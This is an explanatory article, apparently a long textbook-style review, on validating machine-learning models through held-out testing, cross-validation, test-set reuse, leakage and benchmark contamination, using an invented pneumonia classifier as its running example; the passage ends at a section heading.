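# How Data-Driven Models Are Validated: Held-Out Testing and Targeted Adversarial Probing

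## What does it mean to validate a data-driven model?

A data-driven model is a computer model that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules or laws that somebody wrote down, as older models do. Such models include spam filters, programs that read medical scans, controllers that learn to steer a robot by trial and error, and the language models behind chatbots. Validating a data-driven model means judging whether it is fit for a stated use. Engineers can judge a bridge or a simulation partly by reasoning from its design, but they can do little of this with a data-driven model, so they have to rely mainly on testing. Testers can score the model on examples that its developers kept out of training, or deliberately search for inputs that make it fail.

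In the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace prediction without a theory to 1693, when the astronomer Edmund Halley used birth and death records from Breslau to make a table of how many people of each age were alive. From the table, Halley could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year and calculate a fair price for an annuity, without explaining why people die.

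### Fitting a model to examples

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, one built from physical laws and the other from examples. To build the first, physicists start with equations for the flow of ice, and programmers write code to solve them. The second, the data-driven model, is built from pairs of inputs and outputs called training data. The inputs are the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it, and the output is the speed of the glacier. Here the pairs came from a simplified physics simulation, but they can also come from measurements. The model's builders choose a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a program that changes the parameters until the formula's outputs are close to the speeds in the training data.

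The adjusting is easiest to see in the Perceptron, a machine the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. As Hardt and Recht describe it, the machine multiplied each pixel's value by a coefficient, added up the results, and chose one class if the sum was positive and the other otherwise. Whenever it put a training image in the wrong class, it corrected the coefficients a little. Modern neural networks stack many such layers and may have billions of parameters, but the Perceptron's correction was a case of the stochastic gradient method, which is still the main way to fit models today.

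The fitting program uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, to guide its corrections. For the glacier, the loss was the squared difference between the predicted speed and the speed in the data, and training lowered its average over all the pairs. For a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a class, the simplest measure is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the average of those is the error rate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) points out that a model can be judged by a measure other than the loss used to train it. Developers usually train a classifier on a smoother loss, because the error rate changes in jumps and gives the fitting program no direction for its corrections.

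A low loss on the training data is, by itself, very little evidence that a model will work on new data. A program that stored every training image with its label would make no errors on those images but could not label a new one. Real models can move towards this kind of memorisation by fitting accidents of the training data along with the underlying pattern, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore judge a model on held-out data, which are examples they kept back from training. They hope to find generalisation, meaning good performance on new cases from the population that interests them.

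### An invented classifier for pneumonia

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chest X-rays, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The labels come from a reference standard, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines in its glossary of AI terms as the best available method of establishing the patient's true state. The standard might be the agreed reading of several radiologists, and it can be wrong.

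The developer randomly splits the images into a training set of 8,000, a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,000. The developer trains several versions of the classifier on the training set, each with different settings, such as the number of layers, and keeps the version that does best on the validation set. The developer then uses the test set once, on that version. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 test images correctly, an error rate of 5%.

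The developer needs a second held-out set of images because the model that scored best on the first set probably benefited from some luck. Its score on the first set therefore tends to overstate how well it performs. Its score on the second set doesn't have this bias, because those images weren't used to choose the model.

Whether a 5% error rate is good depends on how common pneumonia is among the test patients and which kinds of errors the program makes. If only 50 of the 1,000 test patients had pneumonia, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would also get 950 right. The error rate gives a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equal weight, but doctors would not.

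### The missing specification

Unlike the 10,000 labeled images, the next patient's image has no label giving the right answer, and there is no written specification from which anyone could work it out. A program that sorts a list of numbers does have a specification, which is that the output must contain the same numbers in ascending order. A few lines of code can check any output against it. Nobody can write a similar specification relating pixel values to pneumonia, and that is the main reason to train a model.

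*MLGuard* (2023) describes the same gap in software that detects epileptic seizures from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers have built many such models, and each is reliable only under conditions that its developers often did not write down. A false alarm can lead to a wrong diagnosis and drugs with side effects.

Safety engineering relies heavily on specifications, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) estimates how much is lost without them. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends verification and testing methods for software, and the paper calculates the weighted share of each that remains usable. Without a specification, the share is about half for both. With a specification but a program nobody can interpret, it is only about a quarter for verification methods, compared with 97% for testing methods. Testing is therefore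 limited much more by having nothing to compare the program's answers with than by opacity. Labelled examples solve this problem only for the inputs that have labels.

### From the examples to the population

Everything else has to come by inference from the labelled cases to the unlabelled ones. The standard inference treats the test images as a sample from a population, the whole range of cases about which the tester wants to know something. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the two quantities involved. For a model f and n test cases, each with an input x and a label y, the empirical error is the average loss on the test set:

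R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the chosen measure of error. In the X-ray case the sum is 50 and n is 1,000, which gives 0.05. The expected error is the average over the population itself:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can observe R(f), but the empirical error is an estimate of it. How close the estimate is depends on the size of the test set and on whether the developers have used that set before.

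It also depends on how the cases got into the test set. The usual assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that drawing one case doesn't affect which others are drawn. Five X-rays of the same patient break this condition, since a model that fails on one will probably fail on the rest. Identically distributed means that every case comes from the same source, with the same mix of kinds of cases.

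Even a perfect i.i.d. sample provides information only about the population it came from. A hospital needs to know how the model will perform on the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs it will receive in use, with their frequencies. A difference between the two populations is called a distribution shift. FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), lists differences in healthcare setting, input device, sex and age as places where a device may be systematically wrong for part of its intended population.

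### Verification, and two meanings of "validation"

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that they built the system right, from validation, which checks that they built the right system. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) repeats this wording. For a physics simulation, Jakeman and colleagues describe verification as checking that the simulation solves the equations correctly, and validation as checking that it solves the correct equations.

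Some of the first kind of checking carries over to data-driven models. A developer can generate artificial data from a known model, train on them, and see whether the procedure recovers that model. This would catch a bug in the training code, but it would not show whether 8,000 X-rays from one city are suitable for training a classifier that has to work in another, because in a data-driven model the training data play roughly the role that equations used to play.

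Validation is always for a particular purpose. Jakeman and colleagues leave the required accuracy to the people who will rely on the model. A precision of 1% might be enough for a forecast of sea-level rise, but aircraft design may need much higher precision. They also distinguish the conditions under which a model is tested from those under which it is used. In their example, a glacier modeller validates against recent changes at the grounding line, where the ice leaves the land and begins to float, but wants to predict the glacier's mass in 2100, for which no data exist. They class the routine score on separate test data as verification, not validation, and consider it insufficient even for that, because a single score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

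Machine learning also uses "validation" in a much narrower sense. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the current names of the training, validation and test sets to Brian Ripley's 1996 definitions, in which the validation set is used to tune a classifier and the test set to assess the finished one. Medical researchers had long used "validation" for the assessment itself. When Gulshan and colleagues published a well-known classifier for diabetic eye disease in a medical journal in 2016, they called their tuning images the "tuning set" and their final test images the "validation set". A later team that reproduced the work had to switch the names back.

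Regulators have not settled on one usage either. FDA guidance reserves "validation" for objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and asks manufacturers not to apply the word to training and tuning. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the guidance was still a draft and that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the coming fiscal year. In contrast, *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines "validation data" as the data used to tune a system and "testing data" as the data used to evaluate it independently. A firm selling the pneumonia classifier in both markets would therefore have 1,000 "validation" images in the EU that it should call something else in the US. The simplest solution is to use "validation set" for the tuning data and "validation"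 alone for the whole process of judging fitness for use.

### Two ways of testing

Suppose the pneumonia classifier misreads every image from one type of portable scanner, and its developer does not know this. Such images make up 0.1% of cases, so a random test set of 1,000 will contain one on average and may well contain none. In a health service that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, the flaw would cause 100 of the roughly 5,000 wrong readings. If staff use that scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, those 100 errors may be the most serious.

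Held-out testing measures how often a model errs on a population. The tester draws cases at random, keeps them out of training, runs the finished model on them and counts the mistakes. The procedure is the same however the model works inside. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes it as a single trick of splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. Freiesleben and Zezulka date its rise to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had funded translation and machine vision projects that promised a great deal and needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. The method gives the X-ray classifier an error rate of 5%. Each kind of patient affects that figure in proportion to how often such patients turn up, so the portable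 scanner hardly affects it.

Targeted probing tests whether and where a model fails. The tester picks or constructs inputs that may expose a particular weakness, however rare those inputs are in practice. A radiographer who knows that portable machines produce different pictures might collect 50 images from each type of scanner. The classifier would get all 50 wrong from the one type it fails on, revealing the flaw within an afternoon. Another tester might blur the images, or run a program that alters one slightly until the classifier's answer changes. An input altered or constructed so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. These tests don't give an error rate for patients at large, because the tester, not the hospital's caseload, determined how many portable images were in the sample. Probing also depends on what the tester thinks to try, so someone who never considered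 scanners might probe for a month and find nothing.

Neither result yet establishes whether the classifier is fit for use. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the missing step as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M on a set of models F supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. A hospital considering buying the classifier would like to claim that it errs on about one patient in twenty, and that no machine in the building makes its answers worthless. Which of these claims can 950 right answers out of 1,000 support, and on what assumptions? What can the hospital claim after a search that found a failure, or after one that found none?

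## How does a held-out test set measure generalisation?

The pneumonia classifier's empirical error of 5% on 1,000 test images is an estimate of its expected error. If the test images meet a few conditions, a short calculation shows how far off the estimate is likely to be.

### From the test images to the population

Suppose the developer finishes the classifier f first and only then draws an image at random from the population. The loss on that image is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the expected loss is the probability of a wrong answer, which is the expected error R(f). The same goes for every other image in the test set. Since the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values,

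E[R̂(f)] = (1/n) · [R(f) + R(f) + … + R(f)] = R(f)

On average, then, the empirical error is neither too high nor too low. A particular test set can still contain more hard images than usual by chance. When the draws are independent, hard and easy images tend to cancel out, and the variance of the empirical error is

Var[R̂(f)] = R(f) · (1 − R(f)) / n

This variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical gap between the measured and true error rates, and halving it takes four times as many images. Neither formula depends on how the classifier works inside, so a neural network with a billion parameters needs no more test images than a one-line rule with the same error rate.

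Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this inference. The test data must be independent of the model, which is why the developer in the derivation finished the classifier before drawing any images. The test cases must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

None of the three is strictly necessary. A developer who has already used the test set a few times can still learn something from it, but the margin of error may be much wider. A random sample from a definite population can replace fully independent draws. If a hospital picks 1,000 different images at random from the 100,000 it took last year, the draws aren't quite independent because no image can come up twice, but this makes the estimate slightly more precise. Neighbouring values in a time series, such as hourly electricity demand, resemble each other, so they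 aren't independent either, but it can be enough that the statistical pattern stays the same over time (stationarity), or that the average over one long series approaches the average over the population (ergodicity). How much data is enough depends on the claim. A few hundred images are enough to show that a classifier beats tossing a coin, but too few to distinguish an accuracy of 95% from one of 95.5%.

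### The margin of error

For the pneumonia classifier, the developer can put the observed error of 0.05 in place of the unknown R(f):

standard error ≈ √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

The average of many independent losses roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Since 1.96 × 0.0069 ≈ 0.0135, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. If many developers drew their own test sets and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point on each side would take about 7,300 images.

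The bell curve is only an approximation, and a poor one when the model makes very few errors. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need it. For any fixed model and any loss between 0 and 1,

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 2ε²n = ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. For n = 1,000, the guaranteed 95% margin is therefore ε = √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points each way. This is about three times the approximate margin, partly because the inequality also has to cover models that are right only half the time, whose scores vary most.

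Now suppose the developer scores 1,000 candidate classifiers on these same images and keeps the best. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the standard calculation for this case. The probability that at least one of k scores misses by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, a step called the union bound:

P(at least one score misses by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

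Setting this to 0.05 with k = 1,000 gives 2ε²n = ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6, so ε = √(10.6/2,000) ≈ 0.073. The margin widens from 4.3 points to 7.3. A million candidates would widen it only to 9.4 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of k.

The winning candidate's score also tends to be higher than its true accuracy. If all 1,000 candidates had a true accuracy of 95% and made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would score about 97%. The developer in the X-ray example therefore chose the classifier on a validation set and kept the test set for one final score.

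Sampling error limits comparisons between language models too. According to *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), gaps of less than about 2 points between models on its 899-question benchmark could be due to chance. The order of the top ten models was fairly stable. The leading model stayed first in 94% of 1,000 trials that each used a random half of the questions.

### Cross-validation

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) advises against using a single held-out set when data are scarce. Suppose a hospital has only 200 labelled X-rays of a rare disease and holds back 40 for testing. If the classifier scores 95% on those 40, the margin of error is nearly 7 percentage points each way, and the classifier has lost a fifth of its training data.

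Cross-validation uses every image for both training and testing. In the ten-fold version, the developer shuffles the 200 images and divides them into ten folds of 20. The developer trains a classifier on nine folds and scores it on the tenth, then repeats this with a new classifier and a different fold left out, until each fold has been the test fold once. The cross-validation error is the average of the 200 losses. Usually the developer then trains a final classifier on all 200 images and reports the cross-validation error as if it had been measured on that classifier.

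But the developer never tested the final classifier. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) separate two quantities that the cross-validation average might estimate. The first is the error of the model fitted to the data at hand, which a hospital wants to know. The second is the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from other datasets of the same size, which is more useful to a researcher comparing procedures. They prove that in ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the second better than the first.

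The proof uses a classical result about linear regression. Under these assumptions, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The fitted model's true error depends only on the coefficients and the cross-validation error depends only on the residuals, so, given the inputs, the cross-validation error contains no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual. If two laboratories measured outcomes for the same inputs, each could estimate its own model's error just as well from the other's cross-validation.

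This matters less when there are far more cases than parameters, since the fits from different datasets are then nearly the same, and more when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. The proof covers only linear regression, though Bates and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found the same weak relationship elsewhere. A plain held-out score avoids the problem if the hospital uses the same model that the developer tested. If the developer first retrains it on all the data, the problem returns in a milder form.

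The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation are too narrow. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. The standard formula treats the losses on different cases as independent, but cross-validation uses each case for both training and testing, so the losses tend to rise and fall together.

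Bates and colleagues correct the width of the intervals using nested cross-validation, which measures how much the estimate varies across many subsamples of the data. In many of their examples, this brought the intervals close to the intended coverage. The term "nested cross-validation" more often refers to a way of choosing settings. For each test fold, the developer runs a second cross-validation within the other nine folds, picks the settings that do best there, and then scores the result on the test fold. Since the test fold plays no part in the choice, choosing settings that did well partly by luck doesn't inflate the score.

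### How held-out scoring became a public contest

Machine learning researchers mostly share test sets with one another. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles as early as 1959, in a thesis on handwriting recognition, and mailed the dataset to other researchers. The practice became a norm only when DARPA adopted what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the Common Task Framework. The framework replaced grand aims with a concrete task, public training data and a score on data that the competitors had not seen. An example of the earlier aims is a 1966 project in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer.

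*Pre-read* (Narayanan, 2024) describes the framework as a response to a credibility crisis in language technology. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) notes that TIMIT, one of the oldest shared datasets, is for speech recognition. By the 2010s, researchers in most of the field had to beat the best published score on some benchmark to get a new method accepted.

Benchmark creators put their test sets on the internet, contrary to the textbook rule that a test set should be locked away until the end. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Most of those papers would have involved many evaluations beyond the one they reported.

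### What a reused test set gives away

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model becomes dependent on the held-out data. The union bound in its simple form then no longer applies, because it holds only if the developer fixed all the candidates before seeing any scores.

Suppose the pneumonia developer tests ten classifiers in turn, designing each in light of the scores so far. Each score can take 1,001 values, from 0 right to 1,000 right. The second classifier could therefore be any of 1,001, and the tenth any of 1,001⁹. A safe bound has to cover all the classifiers that the developer might have ended up testing, and its margin is

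√((ln 40 + 9 · ln 1,001) / 2,000) ≈ 0.18

That is 18 points, compared with 5.5 for ten classifiers fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt observe that the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, instead of the square root of that number's logarithm.

A competitor can reach errors of this size without any model. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no for 1,000 test images, and the competitor submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Some lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The competitor reverses every answer in the lists that score below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all the lists for each image. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, and the vote combines this information. The vote would be right on about 79% of the test images but no better than chance on new ones.

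A held-out score can be inflated without anyone cheating. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common workflow on 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin toss. They split the cases into equal training and held-out halves. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out half, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50% and the sampling error with 10,000 cases is only about 1 point. Checking the attributes against the held-out half, which looked like a precaution, inflated the score by selecting attributes that correlated with the label there by chance.

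### Rationing the feedback

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets the analyst reuse the held-out data safely by restricting access to them. The analyst can do anything with the training data but has to submit each classifier to the algorithm, which calculates its accuracy on both sets. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns only the training accuracy. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added. Once it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops returning results. It also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't learn much by probing for the exact cut-off.

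The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one record. With this technique, the number of questions an analyst can safely ask grows exponentially with the amount of held-out data, as long as overfitting occurs on only a few of them. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

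The mathematical guarantee is much more demanding than the simulation. Under the theorem's formula, giving 1,000 answers accurate to within 5 points, at 95% confidence, would take about 7 million held-out cases even with a budget of one. The simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, so its success is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder solves the narrower problem of keeping the best score on a leaderboard accurate. The organiser chooses a step size, for example 1 percentage point. If a submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than a step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If a competitor's best error is 5%, a new classifier with an error of 4.6% leaves the displayed score at 5%, while one with an error of 3.8% changes it to 4%.

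If the Ladder updates its displayed score only for improvements of at least 1 point, the score can improve only about 100 times, regardless of the number of submissions. The error bound therefore has to cover far fewer possible sequences of scores, and the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. In Blum and Hardt's tests, a deliberate attack soon made a Kaggle-style leaderboard inaccurate but biased the Ladder only slightly. On submissions from a real competition, the Ladder's ranking was very close to the competition's original ranking.

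Competitors can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also gives no score to submissions that don't beat the best one so far, so it is less useful to developers who want to know how each submission performed.

### How much overfitting happened in practice

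In 2019 two overlapping teams checked whether years of reuse had made real test sets less reliable. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs that had driven progress in image recognition for most of the decade. The researchers took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested models published over a decade on them.

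Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss amounted to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap, caused by tuning models to the old test set; a distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new populations; and ordinary sampling error. Sampling error was at most about 1 point on ImageNet, too small to explain the drop there.

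If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have suffered most, since their developers had the longest history of scores to build on. Gains on the old test set would then have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite, and summarised it for CIFAR-10 with a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

By this formula, a model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old images improved from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

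"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that a distribution gap between the original and new test sets was the main cause of the drop in accuracy, and shows how easily such a gap can arise. The researchers recorded what share of paid online workers agreed that each photograph showed the stated object. They then made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, with average agreement of 73%, 85% and 93%. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. This detail of photograph selection thus affected accuracy more than the choice between most of the models. The study can't exclude every effect of reusing the original test set, because overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount would not change the slope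 of the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy.

Kaggle, an online competition platform, randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Both parts normally come from the same distribution, so a gap between the scores points to overfitting through repeated use of the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

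Of these, 34 were scored by plain accuracy. In most of them, the public and private accuracies differed by less than 2 points on average, about equally often in either direction. Five had larger gaps, but their test sets had other problems. One public test set had only 90 cases, and another competition's roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people. In the four competitions with the most submissions, one of which had more than 35,000, the gap was at most about 1 point even among the top tenth of entries. But statistical tests found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top entries, so there was probably some mild overfitting.

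Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set to protect against the effects of reuse, but the pneumonia developer has only 1,000. Kaggle's competitors also knew that the private score would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to tune their models too closely to the public test set. A company that will publish its only test score has less reason to avoid such tuning.

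### Why reuse did so little damage

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations. Researchers may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, since they tend to build on a result only if it clearly improves on the previous best. Or the models they try may be too similar for selection to do much harm. Two classifiers that agree on 99% of the test images can't differ in accuracy by more than 1 point, so testing both adds little chance of a luckily high score. The image models did share many of their errors on CIFAR-10, which fits the second explanation, but the experiments don't settle which is right.

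Roelofs and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that scores reveal less about the labels when a task has more classes. A competitor who learns that an answer is wrong knows the right one if there are only two classes, but still has 999 possibilities if there are 1,000.

In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks worked because researchers used them to rank models, and rankings carry over to new data far better than scores do. To make a deliberately hard test of whether rankings carry over, researchers created ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

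A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how this could happen. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty, and let difficulty follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns its input into a probability between 0 and 1, and is larger for larger inputs. Harder images raise μ and lower every classifier's accuracy, but the one with the most skill stays on top. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It would fail if some classifiers were good at one kind of image and others at another.

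The fall in accuracy on ImageNet was more than ten times the sampling error, and it came from a systematic difference in the images. *Position* (2025) overstates the problem and gets its cause wrong when it calls specific accuracy numbers essentially meaningless because small random fluctuations easily sway them. The original scores were reasonable estimates for the population they came from, but even a careful attempt to recreate that population produced a different one. A hospital choosing between two pneumonia classifiers can take some comfort from the stability of rankings, but it can't assume that the winner's 95% accuracy will hold for its own patients. It needs to know the accuracy on those patients to decide whether to use either classifier.

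Even the rankings are less reliable for language models. *Position* notes that they are stable only among models trained on the same data, as the ImageNet models were, whereas language model developers each collect their own web text and other training data. A model may rank higher because its training happened to include more practice on similar questions. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. That would not help with benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change which strong model comes first.

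## When does a good held-out score mislead?

The pneumonia classifier's 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points each way, which covers only chance variation in which test images were drawn. It doesn't cover wrong labels, or test images that resemble the training images more than future patients' images will. If there is such a problem, collecting more test images only narrows the margin around the wrong number. Keevers (2019) lists more than a dozen such problems in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's defence science agency. Keevers argues that cross-validation checks only whether a model agrees with its data, so it can't reveal faults in the data.

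### Related cases on both sides of the split

Suppose the developer's 10,000 X-rays came from 2,500 patients, with four images each, and the developer put a random 80% of the images in the training set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other three images are also in the test set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of the test images show patients who also appear in the training set. The classifier may pick up on a pacemaker or an unusual rib cage and repeat the label that went with it, which raises its score but doesn't help with new patients. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the model benefits in testing from information it won't have in use. The developer can prevent it by splitting the data by patient, so that all four of a patient's images go into the same set.

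Developers can also cause leakage while preparing the data. Keevers mentions accidentally leaving the answer among the inputs and rescaling all the data before splitting it, which lets averages from the test cases influence training.

Splitting by group changes what the score estimates. Keevers's example is a model of pupils' marks, which depend partly on the school and partly on the pupil. Suppose differences between schools contribute a variance of 20, and differences between pupils that the model can't see contribute 80. If the training data include many pupils from a school, the model can learn how far that school's marks are above or below average, and its mean squared error on another pupil there is about 80. At a school missing from the training data, it has to guess the school's effect too, so

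error at a new school ≈ 80 + 20 = 100

Leaving out one pupil at a time estimates the error of 80, and leaving out one school at a time estimates the error of 100. A random split of pupils gives an estimate in between, depending on how many test pupils attend schools in the training data. A head teacher whose school is in the data needs the lower figure, while a ministry that wants to use the model in other schools needs the higher one. Keevers quotes Wang and Gelman's warning that there is no clear protocol for splitting data with several levels like this.

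Random splits also produce scores that are too high for data collected over time. A model that has the electricity demand for two o'clock and four o'clock can easily estimate the demand at three, but a forecaster doesn't have the four o'clock figure. The usual alternative is to train on earlier data and test on later data, sometimes with a gap between them so that the first test values can't be easily guessed from the last training values.

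Many researchers have published results without taking these precautions. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. That total doesn't show how common leakage is, but some of the reviews it was compiled from give proportions. The survey's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), lists one medical review that found errors in 21 of 24 papers and a genomics review that found them in 23 of 41. Reviewers may have looked where they already suspected trouble, so the rate across science could be lower.

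The total, however, is probably far too low. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, from the survey authors' newsletter, raises it to about 650 papers and suggests that even this is a vast underestimate. In many fields where researchers have looked systematically, most of the papers they sampled had leakage. Prominent papers can have it too. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

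### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on a large part of the web, and many benchmark questions are on the web too. Researchers call it contamination when test questions get into the training data.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a common defence against contamination, where benchmark questions appear in the training data. The developers cut the questions into overlapping runs of eight words or word fragments, then searched every training document for those runs. They gave rare runs more weight and deleted any document whose overlap score was 0.85 or higher. They found that contamination was rare in all their data, and most of the matches they removed were near-exact copies. They acknowledge that the scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

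*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) estimates how often such disguised copies occur. The researchers compared texts by meaning instead of wording, using all the fine-tuning data of a language model called Olmo 3 and 1% of its much larger pretraining data. They estimated the natural rate of duplicates at 4 items in 10,000. This rate is low, but when they trained a model on duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its score rose by about 20 points. It rose just as much on MuSR questions whose duplicates the model had not seen, so holding back some of the questions would not have exposed the problem. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions did not raise the score.

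Training on exact copies of test questions can raise a model's score substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a small language model on six benchmarks. One trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5%. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, 3,735 entries in all, and averaged 53.3%. The third trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. The leaked questions thus produced more than half the improvement that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

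In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix problems in real open-source software. Scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to prompt three others about each task, over as many as 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original fix or the wording of the problem. The audit shows that the models' training data included some of the test, but not how much this raised their scores.

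Keeping the questions private should help, though there is little evidence so far that it makes a benchmark last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated, meaning the top models' scores were too close together to rank them. Private test sets made little difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, and models can also saturate a benchmark by becoming good at the task.

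### A different population

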